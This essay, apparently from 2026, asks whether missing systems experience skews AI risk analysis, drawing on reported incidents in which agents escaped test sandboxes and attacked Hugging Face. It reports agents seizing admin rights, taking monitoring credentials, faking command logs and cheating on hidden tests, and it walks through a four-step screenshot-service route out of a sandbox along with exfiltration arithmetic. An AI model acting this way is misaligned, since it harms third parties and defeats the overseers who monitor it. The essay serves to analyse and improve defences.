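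UK AISI's researchers reached a similar result when they rebuilt the test as a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

These results suggest that the open network connection was not the only cause of the incidents. In Anthropic's replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The replication was a simulation, and the models wrote that it was one before acting, so the exact rates may not carry over to real systems. But the connection still doesn't easily explain why models in the same environment behaved so differently.

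A sound environment would nevertheless have prevented the harm. Anthropic believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the machines had been isolated as planned, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Cotra calls relying only on secure test environments a "losing battle", because agents will soon be much better at finding holes. She is probably right about environments that depend on software to keep capable agents in, but better hacking would help an agent far less on a machine with no outside connection. An agent that maintains a company's software or handles its email can't be isolated this way, because it needs access to real systems. Its safety therefore depends much more on how the model behaves than it would in a sealed test.

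### Who designed the environments?

Keirstead said the incident made him ask who designed OpenAI's sandbox procedure. OpenAI's technical report, Anthropic's July report and UK AISI's incident report all omit the backgrounds of the people who designed the tests. The METR and Redwood investigation didn't cover the question either, so readers can't tell whether the designers were safety researchers, infrastructure engineers or both.

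The one published detail is evidence against the simple charge that OpenAI lacked people with the right background. At least one of its engineers, Abhishek Bhardwaj, had very relevant experience, having built an open-source sandbox for agents before he joined the company. On 1 July, three days before the outage, he described part of the danger in a conference talk on how to isolate agents. The Stack reports that he warned of models trying to take over a machine "in an overzealous fashion" and recommended giving each sandbox its own small virtual machine. There is no evidence that he designed the environment that failed. OpenAI made such virtual machines compulsory for all jobs in that environment only on 20 July, which suggests that some jobs had been running without them.

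The incidents therefore show which knowledge mattered, but not who lacked it. OpenAI needed someone to notice that the repository was a way out, and someone to understand why isolated agents were writing to each other. Anthropic and Irregular needed a connection test, and UK AISI needed a fresh estimate of what its agents might do online. To connect any of these gaps to a lack of relevant background, an investigator would have to know who reviewed each design, what work they had done before, and whether anyone had asked what the repository could connect to.

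## Has missing systems knowledge made risk analysis worse?

Since the incident reports of 2026 can't show whether inexperience caused the failures, another approach is to work out which mistakes someone who had never run servers would tend to make, and look for them in what people write about AI risk. Five seem likely:

| Mistake | Example | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Merging scenarios that involve different machines | Treating control of a sandbox as access to the weights | Usually too high |
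| Taking protections for granted | Assuming that a sandbox is isolated because its designers meant it to be | Too low |
| Overlooking outbound routes | Counting file uploads but not web requests | Too low |
| Reading infrastructure effects as facts about a model | Calling a task too hard for a model when the test machine ran out of memory | Either |
| Studying attacks that nobody mounts | Assuming an attacker who can edit a fifth of the training data | Too high for that attack, too low for neglected ones |

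If safety researchers make all five mistakes, their estimates could easily be too low overall. But experienced engineers make these mistakes too, so finding one doesn't show that missing systems knowledge caused it.

### Which machine?

Merging different machines is the confusion that Buck Shlegeris, who wrote Redwood Research's post on agent architecture, often meets in conversation.

Some experiments also treat separate machines as one. For example, Carson Denison and colleagues described an agent that edited its own reward function, the program that scores its work. An agent's commands usually run on their own server, and in that layout the edit couldn't happen the way they described. They meant the experiment as a toy example, so taking it as a forecast would be the reader's mistake.

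Sakana AI reported that its "AI scientist", an agent that does research, had edited its own code to give itself more time. The company was running the agent's commands on the same machine as the program that controlled the agent, even though it encouraged other people to use containers. The agent once started too many processes, and another time it filled the disk and crashed the computer. Shlegeris called the arrangement bizarre. It contradicted his expectation that even careless developers would keep the agent's commands and the controlling program on separate machines, and an analyst who relied on that expectation would have underestimated what Sakana's agent could reach.

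### Did OpenAI's weights leave?

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, people argued publicly about the difference between machines. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal and founder of the non-profit Evitable, thought everyone had missed the obvious question of whether the model had copied itself to a computer somewhere else. In *…but have the weights left the server?*, Krueger (2026) demanded that OpenAI prove it hadn't, and he wanted the same proof after every escape from a sandbox.

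Krueger didn't think a rogue copy was likely, and admitted he had held off asking because he didn't want to seem alarmist or ignorant. But he argued that the burden of proof is on AI companies. Other safety-critical industries demand failure rates like one in a million, backed by a detailed written case. He thinks AI companies can't meet that standard in general and so shouldn't be building these systems, but that they could at least give independent experts all the evidence they have that no rogue copy is running.

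In the online discussion of the post, several readers replied that the weights and the sandbox are on different computers. One cited Redwood Research's layout and added that AI companies go to great lengths to protect the servers that hold the weights, so copying them is much harder than leaving a sandbox. Another put the point in terms of probability. If the attack never touched the systems that hold the weights, then

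P(weights left | attack) ≈ P(weights left)

In other words, news of the attack should hardly change anyone's estimate that the weights had been stolen.

The formula is fine if its premise holds. The relevant separation is between the inference server and the machine where the agent's commands run. The reader described it as a separation between weights and inference, which can't be right because a server needs the weights to do inference.

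Krueger asked how such a separation would work. He said he had little computer science background outside machine learning and didn't "know computer security well". He thought a talk OpenAI gave at Black Hat, a security conference, made it sound as if the model had gained full control of "the machine on which it was running". That phrase could mean any of three computers. According to OpenAI, agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox and, later, of a machine underneath the package repository. Neither is the kind of machine that runs the model, so Krueger's reading overstated how close those two break-ins alone came to theft of the model's weights.

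Another reader gave the best answer to the argument from separation. They agreed that it was reasonable to assume the weights were on a different device, but pointed out that two other reasonable assumptions had just turned out to be false: that no path led from the sandbox to the internet, and that OpenAI was closely watching a model with most of its safeguards off.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 10% chance that the separation failed and a 10% chance that the weights left if it did, which makes 1% overall. Someone who wants to know what probably happened can reasonably say that the weights stayed put, but 1% is ten thousand times too high for someone who wants a failure rate of one in a million. Krueger had said from the start that the likelihood wasn't his point, so the replies about separation corrected his understanding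 of the machines but didn't answer his demand.

OpenAI's technical report, published later that summer, contained some evidence for both sides. On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over a cluster of servers and obtained tokens for the company's password storage and access management systems. They also created network connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. So agents could get far into OpenAI's own systems from a sandbox. But one reader had predicted that an intruder moving through the company's network would produce many more signals than one leaving a sandbox, and the agents' activity on that network did trigger the alert that ended the incident.

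OpenAI's clean-up also showed that copies of model weights had been in research storage, which a diagram that shows weights only on the inference server would omit. By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the internal model family. It also moved the saved versions of the affected models to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing their encryption keys. These steps are not evidence of theft, since any careful company would take them after an intruder had got that far into its systems.

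The independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues can't settle the question because it covered 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the day when agents got furthest into OpenAI's own systems.

Systems knowledge was enough to determine which machines mattered and to see that leaving the sandbox was only a first step. An experienced engineer could also have listed the records to check, starting with outgoing traffic from every machine that held a readable copy. But nobody outside the company could tell from general experience whether the separation had held that week. Krueger also asked good questions that he didn't need a security background to ask: whether the logs were sufficient, whether anyone could have tampered with them, and whether OpenAI was relying too heavily on AI to investigate.

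His original question may have been too narrow. One reader pointed out that an agent doesn't need its own copy of its weights to keep running. It needs the scaffold, which is a small program, and a working credential for the company's inference service. The weights would stay where they were while the agent ran unsupervised. Redwood Research thinks that basic monitoring of the inference server should catch blatant cases, but somebody has to set up that monitoring and read its alerts.

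A commenter on Krueger's newsletter mistakenly argued that a stolen model would have to spread itself across ordinary users' machines, because anyone with enough chip memory to hold it would notice that something was using all that memory. This was falsely reassuring, because a thief could rent a server, and its owner would expect a paying customer to use the memory.

These remarks come from a discussion, so it would be unfair to treat them like published threat models. But they show people on both sides making the predicted mistakes, in both directions. Readers also quickly corrected a professor who was willing to say what he didn't know, by explaining the layout to him.

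### The routes out

A practitioner pointed out that a paper on stopping intruders from hiding a model's weights in its answers did not cover the server's log messages, which could also carry the weights out. The paper explicitly assumed that the answers were the only way out, so the omission was more a limit of scope than an error, but a reader could easily remember the paper's 200-day figure and forget the assumption.

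The 2026 incident involved stranger routes. OpenAI let some research jobs read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. On 26 May, agents in a training run used this cache to reach Hugging Face, where they published a small program that forwarded requests to other websites. Their first request through it was a Google search for a file they needed. OpenAI has found no connection between this episode and the July attack.

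In July, agents combined two free public services to send requests that their sandbox couldn't make directly. The method had four steps:

1. The agent wrote a small web page containing a program, and packed the entire page into a very long web address.
2. It asked a public screenshot service to visit that address.
3. The service's browser ran the program, which requested information from other websites and wrote the replies on the page.
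4. The service returned a picture of the page, and the agent read the replies from the picture.

Fetching a web page also sends data out, because the page's address can contain data. Someone who thinks of fetching only as a way to bring data in will miss this. A password or key fits in a single address, but a model's weights would need far more requests. If an address holds 2,000 characters and each carries 6 bits, one request can send 1,500 bytes, so a 1 TB model needs about 670 million requests. At a thousand requests a second, that would take nearly eight days.

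Eight days of such traffic should be hard to miss, but OpenAI's staff had seen agents misusing the repository in June and let them continue. Whether a slow route matters depends on who is monitoring it and whether they would intervene, so calculating its speed is only part of the analysis.

The incident is good evidence that people overlook outbound routes and so make estimates that are too low, but the designers' backgrounds are unknown, so it is poor evidence that safety researchers do this more than others. OpenAI also warns that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap, so even a complete list of routes can be out of date within a month, whoever wrote it.

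### When the test machine changes the score

Risk analysis relies heavily on tests of what models can do. In many of these tests, an agent writes programs and runs them in a container, so the container's memory, time limits and network access can affect the result.

Anthropic's engineers found that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for coding agents, didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of errors mostly unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated the recommendation as a hard limit and killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard used a provider that enforced the recommendation less strictly.

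As Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes, the engineers then ran the same tasks with the same Claude model under six different limits. Three of them show the pattern:

| Resources allowed | Tasks failing because of infrastructure | Success rate compared with the strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
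| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Going from the first row to the second prevented many crashes, but most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Going from the second to the third prevented crashes in another 1.6% of tasks, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if the agent had solved every task that no longer crashed, more than two points of that rise would have come from something else. Anthropic attributes it to agents being able to try approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, a model that writes the mathematics from scratch does fine under a tight memory limit, but some models first install a large collection of data-analysis tools and run out of memory before they start writing the solution.

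The effect is smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about differences of less than 3 points between models until the set-ups are documented and matched.

Some variation in scores comes from chance rather than hardware. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a version of SWE-bench and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. A three-point difference may therefore be due to a better model, a bigger machine or chance.

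Infrastructure also affects which tasks count toward a score. Epoch AI notes that, because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it would have done on the missing 23.

These problems can make a model look weaker than it is, which is dangerous if the test is meant to show that the model can't do something harmful. Network access can make a model look stronger than it is. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reran SWE-bench Pro with restricted internet access and sealed project histories so that agents couldn't look up the published fixes. The score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

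Before the change, Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. Those retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 percentage points of its score, but the score fell by only 14. If its other successes were unaffected, Opus could solve roughly three-quarters of the problems whose answers it had looked up. The open network had inflated its score somewhat, but safety researchers may be more interested that Opus took a shortcut it often didn't need.

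OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. OpenAI uses such measurements in safety decisions and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent the case that a model is safe.

A difference of a few points seldom changes a conclusion about severe harm, unless the model is close to a threshold that triggers stronger safeguards. Measurements of how a model behaves can shift much more. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of attacks could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions of OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, but an attack rate is still hard to interpret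 without a description of the set-up. The lower rate is relevant to customers, although the higher one was relevant in July because the agents were running without those instructions.

During training, a fault in the infrastructure can change what the model learns. OpenAI found a case in which an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, although the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser was running with full administrator rights, which was an ordinary configuration mistake, and used those rights to take control of the machine and change the time. The training system rewarded it, making the model slightly more likely to look for such mistakes elsewhere.

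The opposite error is to mistake a problem with a model for a fault in the infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the attack primarily as a security issue, and only later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. More experience with servers would not obviously have prevented this error.

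### The people who run the servers missed it too

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude was giving worse answers. Some people suspect AI companies of quietly weakening their models when demand is high, and Anthropic denied ever doing so. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, traces the complaints to three faults in how it served the model:

- **Routing.** From 5 August, a small share of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. The share was 0.8% until a routine change on 29 August sent more requests the wrong way. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it was 16%.
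- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer.
- **A compiler bug.** The software that translates code into instructions for Google's chips had a hidden flaw, which sometimes made the most probable token disappear from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the flaw. Engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

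An outside researcher who tested Sonnet 4 on 31 August could have drawn false conclusions about the model. Of 1,000 separate requests sent during the worst hour, about 160 would have gone to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so the bad answers would have clustered in particular conversations, where they could look like a consistent trait of the model.

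Anthropic's engineers were far better placed than such a researcher, but they still didn't open an investigation until late August. Their evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were on. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change, because the change was routine.

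This counts against a simple version of the quality claim. The people who missed the faults run one of the world's largest inference services, so a systems background doesn't always prevent this kind of mistake. It probably helped them find the causes, since an outsider could hardly have traced a missing token to a compiler.

### Attacks that nobody mounts

Researchers in adversarial machine learning study how an attacker could fool, corrupt or copy a machine-learning model. Critics have long complained that the attacks studied in this field are unrealistic, much as critics of AI safety do. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) measures the gap in this field between what academic papers assume about attackers and what companies allow outsiders to do.

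They took the six most studied kinds of attack:

- **Poisoning:** altering the training data to make the model worse.
- **Backdoors:** teaching the model to misbehave when it sees a secret trigger.
- **Evasion:** changing an input so that the model gets it wrong.
- **Model stealing:** copying what a model does by putting many queries to it.
- **Membership inference:** finding out whether a particular record was in the training data.
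- **Attribute inference:** working out properties of the training data from the weights.

Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI in industry filled out an anonymous questionnaire, 201 of them completely. Its 43 questions covered topics like who could see the training data and how many queries an outsider could send. For the academic side, Grosse and colleagues relied on existing surveys of the literature.

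All six attacks were possible against some of the participants' systems, but the papers often assumed that attackers had more access than these systems gave them. An attacker who can see the model's weights and submit inputs has the best chance of evasion, but only 4.1% of participants let outsiders do both. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs and see the model's answers, but not its weights.

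The number of queries shows the mismatch most clearly:

| Queries | Evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many | Participants who allow this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | – | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

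The remaining 19.1% didn't answer. Companies tended to allow either almost no queries or an unlimited number, while most of the papers studied attacks that need a number in between. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million, so this mismatch is less serious than it looks. The rows add up to about 24% of the participants' systems for such an attack, compared with at most 44% for one that needs fewer than 100 queries. The papers' assumptions therefore cut the number of possible targets by almost half, which is a substantial exaggeration but still leaves many targets.

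The pattern for training data is similar. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers in one literature survey, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the data. Fewer than 10.7% of the participants took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it.

An analyst could also go wrong by trusting the companies' access rules. Most participants (71.6%) said that outsiders had no access to their training data, but about a tenth of those participants drew more than three-quarters of it from public sources, where an attacker could alter it before the company downloaded it. And 48.1% of all participants started from someone else's model and trained it further, so an attacker could tamper with the original model. Grosse and colleagues warn that their figures may understate the real threats, because participants could report only the routes they knew about.

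Participants who knew more about security, or about AI security in particular, were not detectably more or less likely to restrict access to their data and models. The statistical test was strict and participants rated their own knowledge, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend on the business model or the type of application. For example, a company that sells answers to queries has to let customers send queries, even if its staff include a security expert.

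The survey describes conditions in 2023 and can't show whether the mismatch persists. It also excluded people who worked only with products like ChatGPT, and many participants used models with fewer than a thousand input features. Its percentages therefore don't apply to companies that run large language models and agents.

The mismatch also doesn't show that the academics lacked a systems background. Security researchers often assume a strong attacker on purpose, because a defence that holds against someone who controls 30% of the data should also hold against someone who controls 1%. Grosse and colleagues say that the field had followed best practice in threat modelling. But it lacked information about how companies set up their systems. Getting that information required asking 271 people, and an engineer who had spent a career at one company wouldn't have had it either.

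## Does dividing the work among specialists answer the charge?

To learn how much access companies give outsiders to their AI systems, researchers asked 271 people who worked with AI in industry. AI safety researchers who have never run a server can likewise ask someone who has. If asking works well enough, each researcher's previous jobs matter much less.

The field's defenders have three other replies. Many threat models don't depend on implementation details. Researchers can learn the lessons of running systems from other people's mistakes. And today's implementation details won't matter much against an AI capable enough to find a path no engineer foresaw.

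### Somebody has to know, but not everybody

Estimating how likely a foreign state is to steal a model's weights draws on knowledge of espionage, cryptography, data centres and model behaviour, and hardly anyone has worked in all of these. Letting only former operators write about the subject would also exclude people who know things operators don't. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI badly needed someone who understood why agents in separate sandboxes were writing to each other.

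Chaver, who estimated how many people work on securing AI infrastructure, describes how such work could get from an idea to a data centre:

1. A policy research organisation picks an objective, such as protecting model weights, and proposes ways to reach it, but doesn't build anything.
2. A technical organisation, such as an AI company or a security start-up, turns the proposals into something usable.
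3. AI companies adopt the result because someone sells it to them, because it becomes part of a standard or of open-source software, or because a regulator requires it.

This has worked at least twice. RAND's report on securing model weights became a voluntary industry standard, and the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was the first to publicly promote ways to verify the location of AI chips. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later mentioned the idea, and NVIDIA developed it as a feature.

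So people who write policy can produce something that engineers will use. But Chaver says that even policy organisations need staff with strong technical security backgrounds, so the knowledge has to come in at the start. Companies have adopted RAND's vocabulary faster than its protections, and the leading ones are still at about the third of its five security levels. Chaver finds the biggest gap in the middle of the path, where proposals are developed. Outside the AI companies, there is often no organisation that could develop a given proposal, so years may pass before an engineer tries to build on its assumptions about servers.

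Google's safety staff describe closer cooperation in *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, an episode of a podcast for site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep large services running. Barnes, a product manager for the safety of Google's models, thinks SREs are unusually good at imagining how a product could go wrong, and wants them to turn the worst possibilities into a few tests that run before every launch. He also wants them to see everything a model receives, because several teams may have added instructions that contradict each other. They should also watch for drift. If a filter that normally blocks 5% of content suddenly blocks 10%, something has probably changed.

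Ferreira, a technical lead for Gemini's safety, says that the team fixing today's model and the team preparing for the next one used to be separate. They now work together because research that once had two years has only a few months. He worries about the lost time, but the change brings researchers closer to live systems. The episode is mostly about harmful content, not stolen weights or escaped agents, and much of what Barnes says about SREs is advice, not a description of current practice.

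Barnes also hopes that engineers and product staff will learn enough about AI risks to share a vocabulary with safety researchers. Without a shared vocabulary, researchers can easily ask the wrong question. Suppose a researcher had asked OpenAI's engineers in June 2026 whether the test sandboxes were connected to the internet. "Not directly" would have been an honest and reassuring answer. The researcher would have learned about the package repository only by asking which machines the sandboxes could reach, and what those machines could reach.

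The benefit of specialist review depends heavily on how often researchers ask for it. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the infrastructure mistakes in the drafts they read, but researchers send them only 30% of the drafts that need review. The reviewer then catches 24% of all the mistakes. A perfect reviewer would raise this to 30%, while sending every draft to the original reviewer would raise it to 80%.

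Specialists who divide the work can also leave part of it undone. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, studied how the agents behaved. Their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the extent of the security compromise, and they didn't see OpenAI's own report before it came out, so their work can't confirm what the company says about its servers.

### What can a threat model leave out?

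A threat model can be useful without describing any infrastructure. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, an episode about METR's 2026 report on unsanctioned deployments inside AI companies, treats a model's motive for starting such a deployment separately from its means and opportunity. The episode attributes the motive to developers rewarding models for solving problems by whatever means the models can find, or, more precisely, for convincing the developers that they have solved them. Someone can test that claim by studying training and watching what models do with hard tasks, without knowing how the company schedules its jobs.

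Leaving out the details can even be an advantage, because a claim about motive applies to every company that trains models this way and remains true when the company replaces its servers.

The trouble starts when the analyst adds a likelihood, a date or a cost. Take the claim that a thief could use a stolen model with a trillion parameters to run 1,000 agents at once. As a statement of what is possible, it's fine. Whether a small criminal group could do it depends on how many chips it takes, and that depends on how much text each agent keeps in its context and how the chips share the weights. The following figures are for H100s with 80 GB of memory each, and assume that a token's cache takes 0.33 MB, as in the earlier example of a smaller model:

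| Context per agent | All chips share one copy of the weights | Each group of 16 chips has its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 54 chips | 192 chips |
| 100,000 tokens | 423 chips | 2,000 chips |

These figures are minimums because they count only the memory for weights and caches. The largest is 37 times the smallest, even though the thief, the model and the number of agents are the same in every case. A group that could quietly rent 54 chips might find it much harder to get 2,000, so an analyst who ignores the difference can't identify the likely thieves.

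How long an unapproved job can run also depends on routine details, such as how often a company compares its running jobs with the approved ones. If the comparison would reveal the job, it can run for at most a day when the company checks every night, but could run for three months when it checks once a quarter.

Such details may be worth learning despite the objection that they change too quickly. Chaver thinks security work depends less than some other safety research, such as interpretability, on how a particular AI system works. For example, limits on outgoing traffic would still be useful if a different kind of AI replaced today's language models.

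### Can you learn it from other people's mistakes?

Researchers who need these details could spend years running servers or read about what went wrong for people who did. Roman Leventov, who had built several databases and distributed systems in a ten-year engineering career, argued for reading. In *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023), written to the fellowship now called MATS, he mostly asked for more teaching in the philosophy of science. He also argued that machine learning courses largely teach engineering, which wouldn't help future alignment researchers unless they planned to study the insides of models.

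A commenter called this "incredibly wrong". They said engineering gives people reasonable intuitions about complex systems and forces them to think concretely. Software engineers can also run experiments very quickly, which makes it harder for them to stay wrong.

Leventov replied that he had meant only machine learning engineering. He agreed that it was useful to know the typical problems of making systems robust, and even to have built a distributed system and watched one's own bugs break it in unexpected ways. But he thought practice was an inefficient way to learn this. He wrote that "smart people learn from others' mistakes" and that reading some material on resilience would give alignment researchers more useful insights than years of hands-on work. He limited the claim to fairly theoretical alignment research and excluded the engineering of AI systems.

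Leventov's opinion deserves some weight, because people with ten years' experience of something don't usually say that others can skip it. But he had both done the work and read about it. A veteran reading about an outage may recognise much of it from experience, so Leventov can't tell from his own case how much a beginner would learn from the same reading. Also, a threat model about stolen weights is closer to the engineering he excluded than to theoretical alignment research.

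Another commenter defended beginners' projects on the inner workings of models by pointing out that people in the traditional sciences often spend years on toy problems that no serious researcher would work on, because this is how they learn to think and to use their tools. The same argument would apply to running a small cluster and breaking it on purpose.

A MATS organiser also replied to the letter, mostly discussing the curriculum. The organiser said that the programme already ran workshops on research strategy and that its seminars aimed for breadth as well as depth. Some alumni might also build their skills in industry before returning to alignment research, but the organiser didn't say how much practical experience researchers need.

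Written incident reports have a weakness that Leventov didn't discuss. The writer already knows the cause, so the report includes the facts that turned out to matter and leaves out hundreds that didn't. In Anthropic's account of its August 2025 faults, for example, readers learn about the routing change that the engineers at first overlooked. Readers could experience some of the difficulty of diagnosis by going through an incident in stages and writing down what they would check before reading on. This would take an afternoon and show them how often they were wrong.

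Even a well-read researcher would still have to ask how a particular company's systems are set up.

### What if the AI finds a way nobody thought of?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left messages in folder names and read websites through a public screenshot service. They were not vastly more capable than people. A system that was vastly more capable might find routes that no engineer today could list, in which case it would hardly matter whether the person who wrote the threat model had ever run a network.

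This is a good reason to be cautious about any form of containment. Anyone who says a company has closed every route is relying on a list somebody wrote, which may be incomplete. According to Axios, AI companies can't guarantee with current systems that agents won't escape their test environments, and researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident may be the last such warning anyone gets. If so, companies can't count on improving their defences after each failure.

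But this argument applies equally to every defence. It implies that a machine with an open internet connection and a machine with no connection are both unsafe against a sufficiently capable system, so it doesn't help a company choose between isolating its test machines and restricting who can read the weights. The company also has to deal with agents whose abilities are limited. The agents in Anthropic's incidents got online because the connection was open, which someone could have discovered in minutes.

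Chaver notes that people often argue for working only on alignment, because a truly superintelligent AI would evade any protection. Chaver calls this view reasonable, but adds that securing infrastructure matters most if AI becomes dangerous before anyone has solved alignment. A defence that would eventually fail could still be worth having for the years it works.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, questions whether there is a level of capability beyond which defence is hopeless. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that the damage a misaligned system can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea might have ruled the world two hundred years ago with its present weapons, but today it is poor and isolated. He thinks people can keep the balance they have now if aligned systems have more resources than misaligned ones. This is less reassuring inside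 a single AI company, where the system that misbehaves may be more capable than any other the company could use to defend itself.

Barak also thinks detection matters more than prevention. He quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who used to say that an alarm protects a house from burglars better than a lock does. Someone trying to get a forbidden answer out of a model has to succeed only once, while someone trying to avoid notice has to succeed every time. If each step of a break-in has a probability *d* of setting off an alarm that people act on, and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing *n* steps unnoticed is

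(1 − *d*)ⁿ

An agent that needs 50 steps, each with a 5% chance of detection, would escape notice about 8% of the time. A more capable agent would escape notice about 60% of the time if it needed only ten steps, or if it needed 50 but cut the risk of each to 1%. Greater capability therefore weakens this defence without making it worthless, and how quickly it does so depends on what the alarms monitor.

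However, the steps are not independent. OpenAI's agents obtained the credentials of the company's monitoring tool on 19 July, and an intruder who disables a monitor avoids every later alarm it would have raised. The formula also holds only if people act on the alarm, which OpenAI's staff had not done on 27 June. An operator would ask about both assumptions, and the answers would change which defence to buy.

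### Can AI supply the missing experience?

A researcher who doesn't know any operators can now ask a model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models can complete half of the tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, when the answers are easy to check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

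Some of these tasks are close to infrastructure work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot trial, gave people eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Each person was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial compared two models, so it can't show whether a beginner with Fable 5 would do as well as an experienced engineer without it, but it suggests that AI help is improving quickly.

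Checking that a sandbox is isolated is much harder than timing a script. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to build a sandbox with no internet access and a test to prove it. The agent writes the rules, and the test passes because it can't reach an outside website. But if the sandbox can still reach a package repository with wider access, it has a route out that the test missed.

The agent may also look for an easier way to pass the test. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model METR had run with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model put exploits into its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary, so there is little reason to think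 that METR exaggerated.

*The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*, an essay on the code behind safety experiments, warns that people with little software background now use agents to build experiments they can't check. One example is a study of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. If a bug makes the reward always zero, the model has nothing to learn from and behaves randomly, and a researcher may conclude that it has chosen not to cheat. The essay's figures for errors in AI-written code are from an earlier generation of tools, and current models probably make fewer. But even a rare bug of this kind is a problem, because the code runs without crashing. An engineer would test the scoring program with an obvious cheat to make sure the score went up.

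Ferreira described the same shortage of checking at Google. Engineers and non-engineers can now produce far more code, but the number of experienced reviewers hasn't grown. He expects models to become reliable enough that people won't need to read every line. Until then, he wants quality control at each important stage, as in a factory, including automatic checks for unexpected network activity.

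### How well did AI investigate AI?

The Hugging Face investigation is a hard test of relying on AI for expert analysis. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from the message board. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the analysis used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits.

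METR's report on the investigation warns that the scale forced the team to delegate heavily to "often-unreliable AI agents". GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that the results were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. The team checked the most important claims by hand. It learned only on its third and last visit that agents had found a way to fake the record of their commands, and it understood several other parts of the story only on the final day.

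The journalist Reed Albergotti concluded in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (2026) that this hope had failed a real-world test. That goes a little too far, because the three investigators could not have read all that material in six days without AI, and Greenblatt thinks they worked out the overall story. But Greenblatt believes that incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI is getting better at helping. The investigators at least knew a lot about how models behave, so they could judge which claims needed checking. A safety researcher who asks an agent about an unfamiliar network may not know which part of the answer to doubt.

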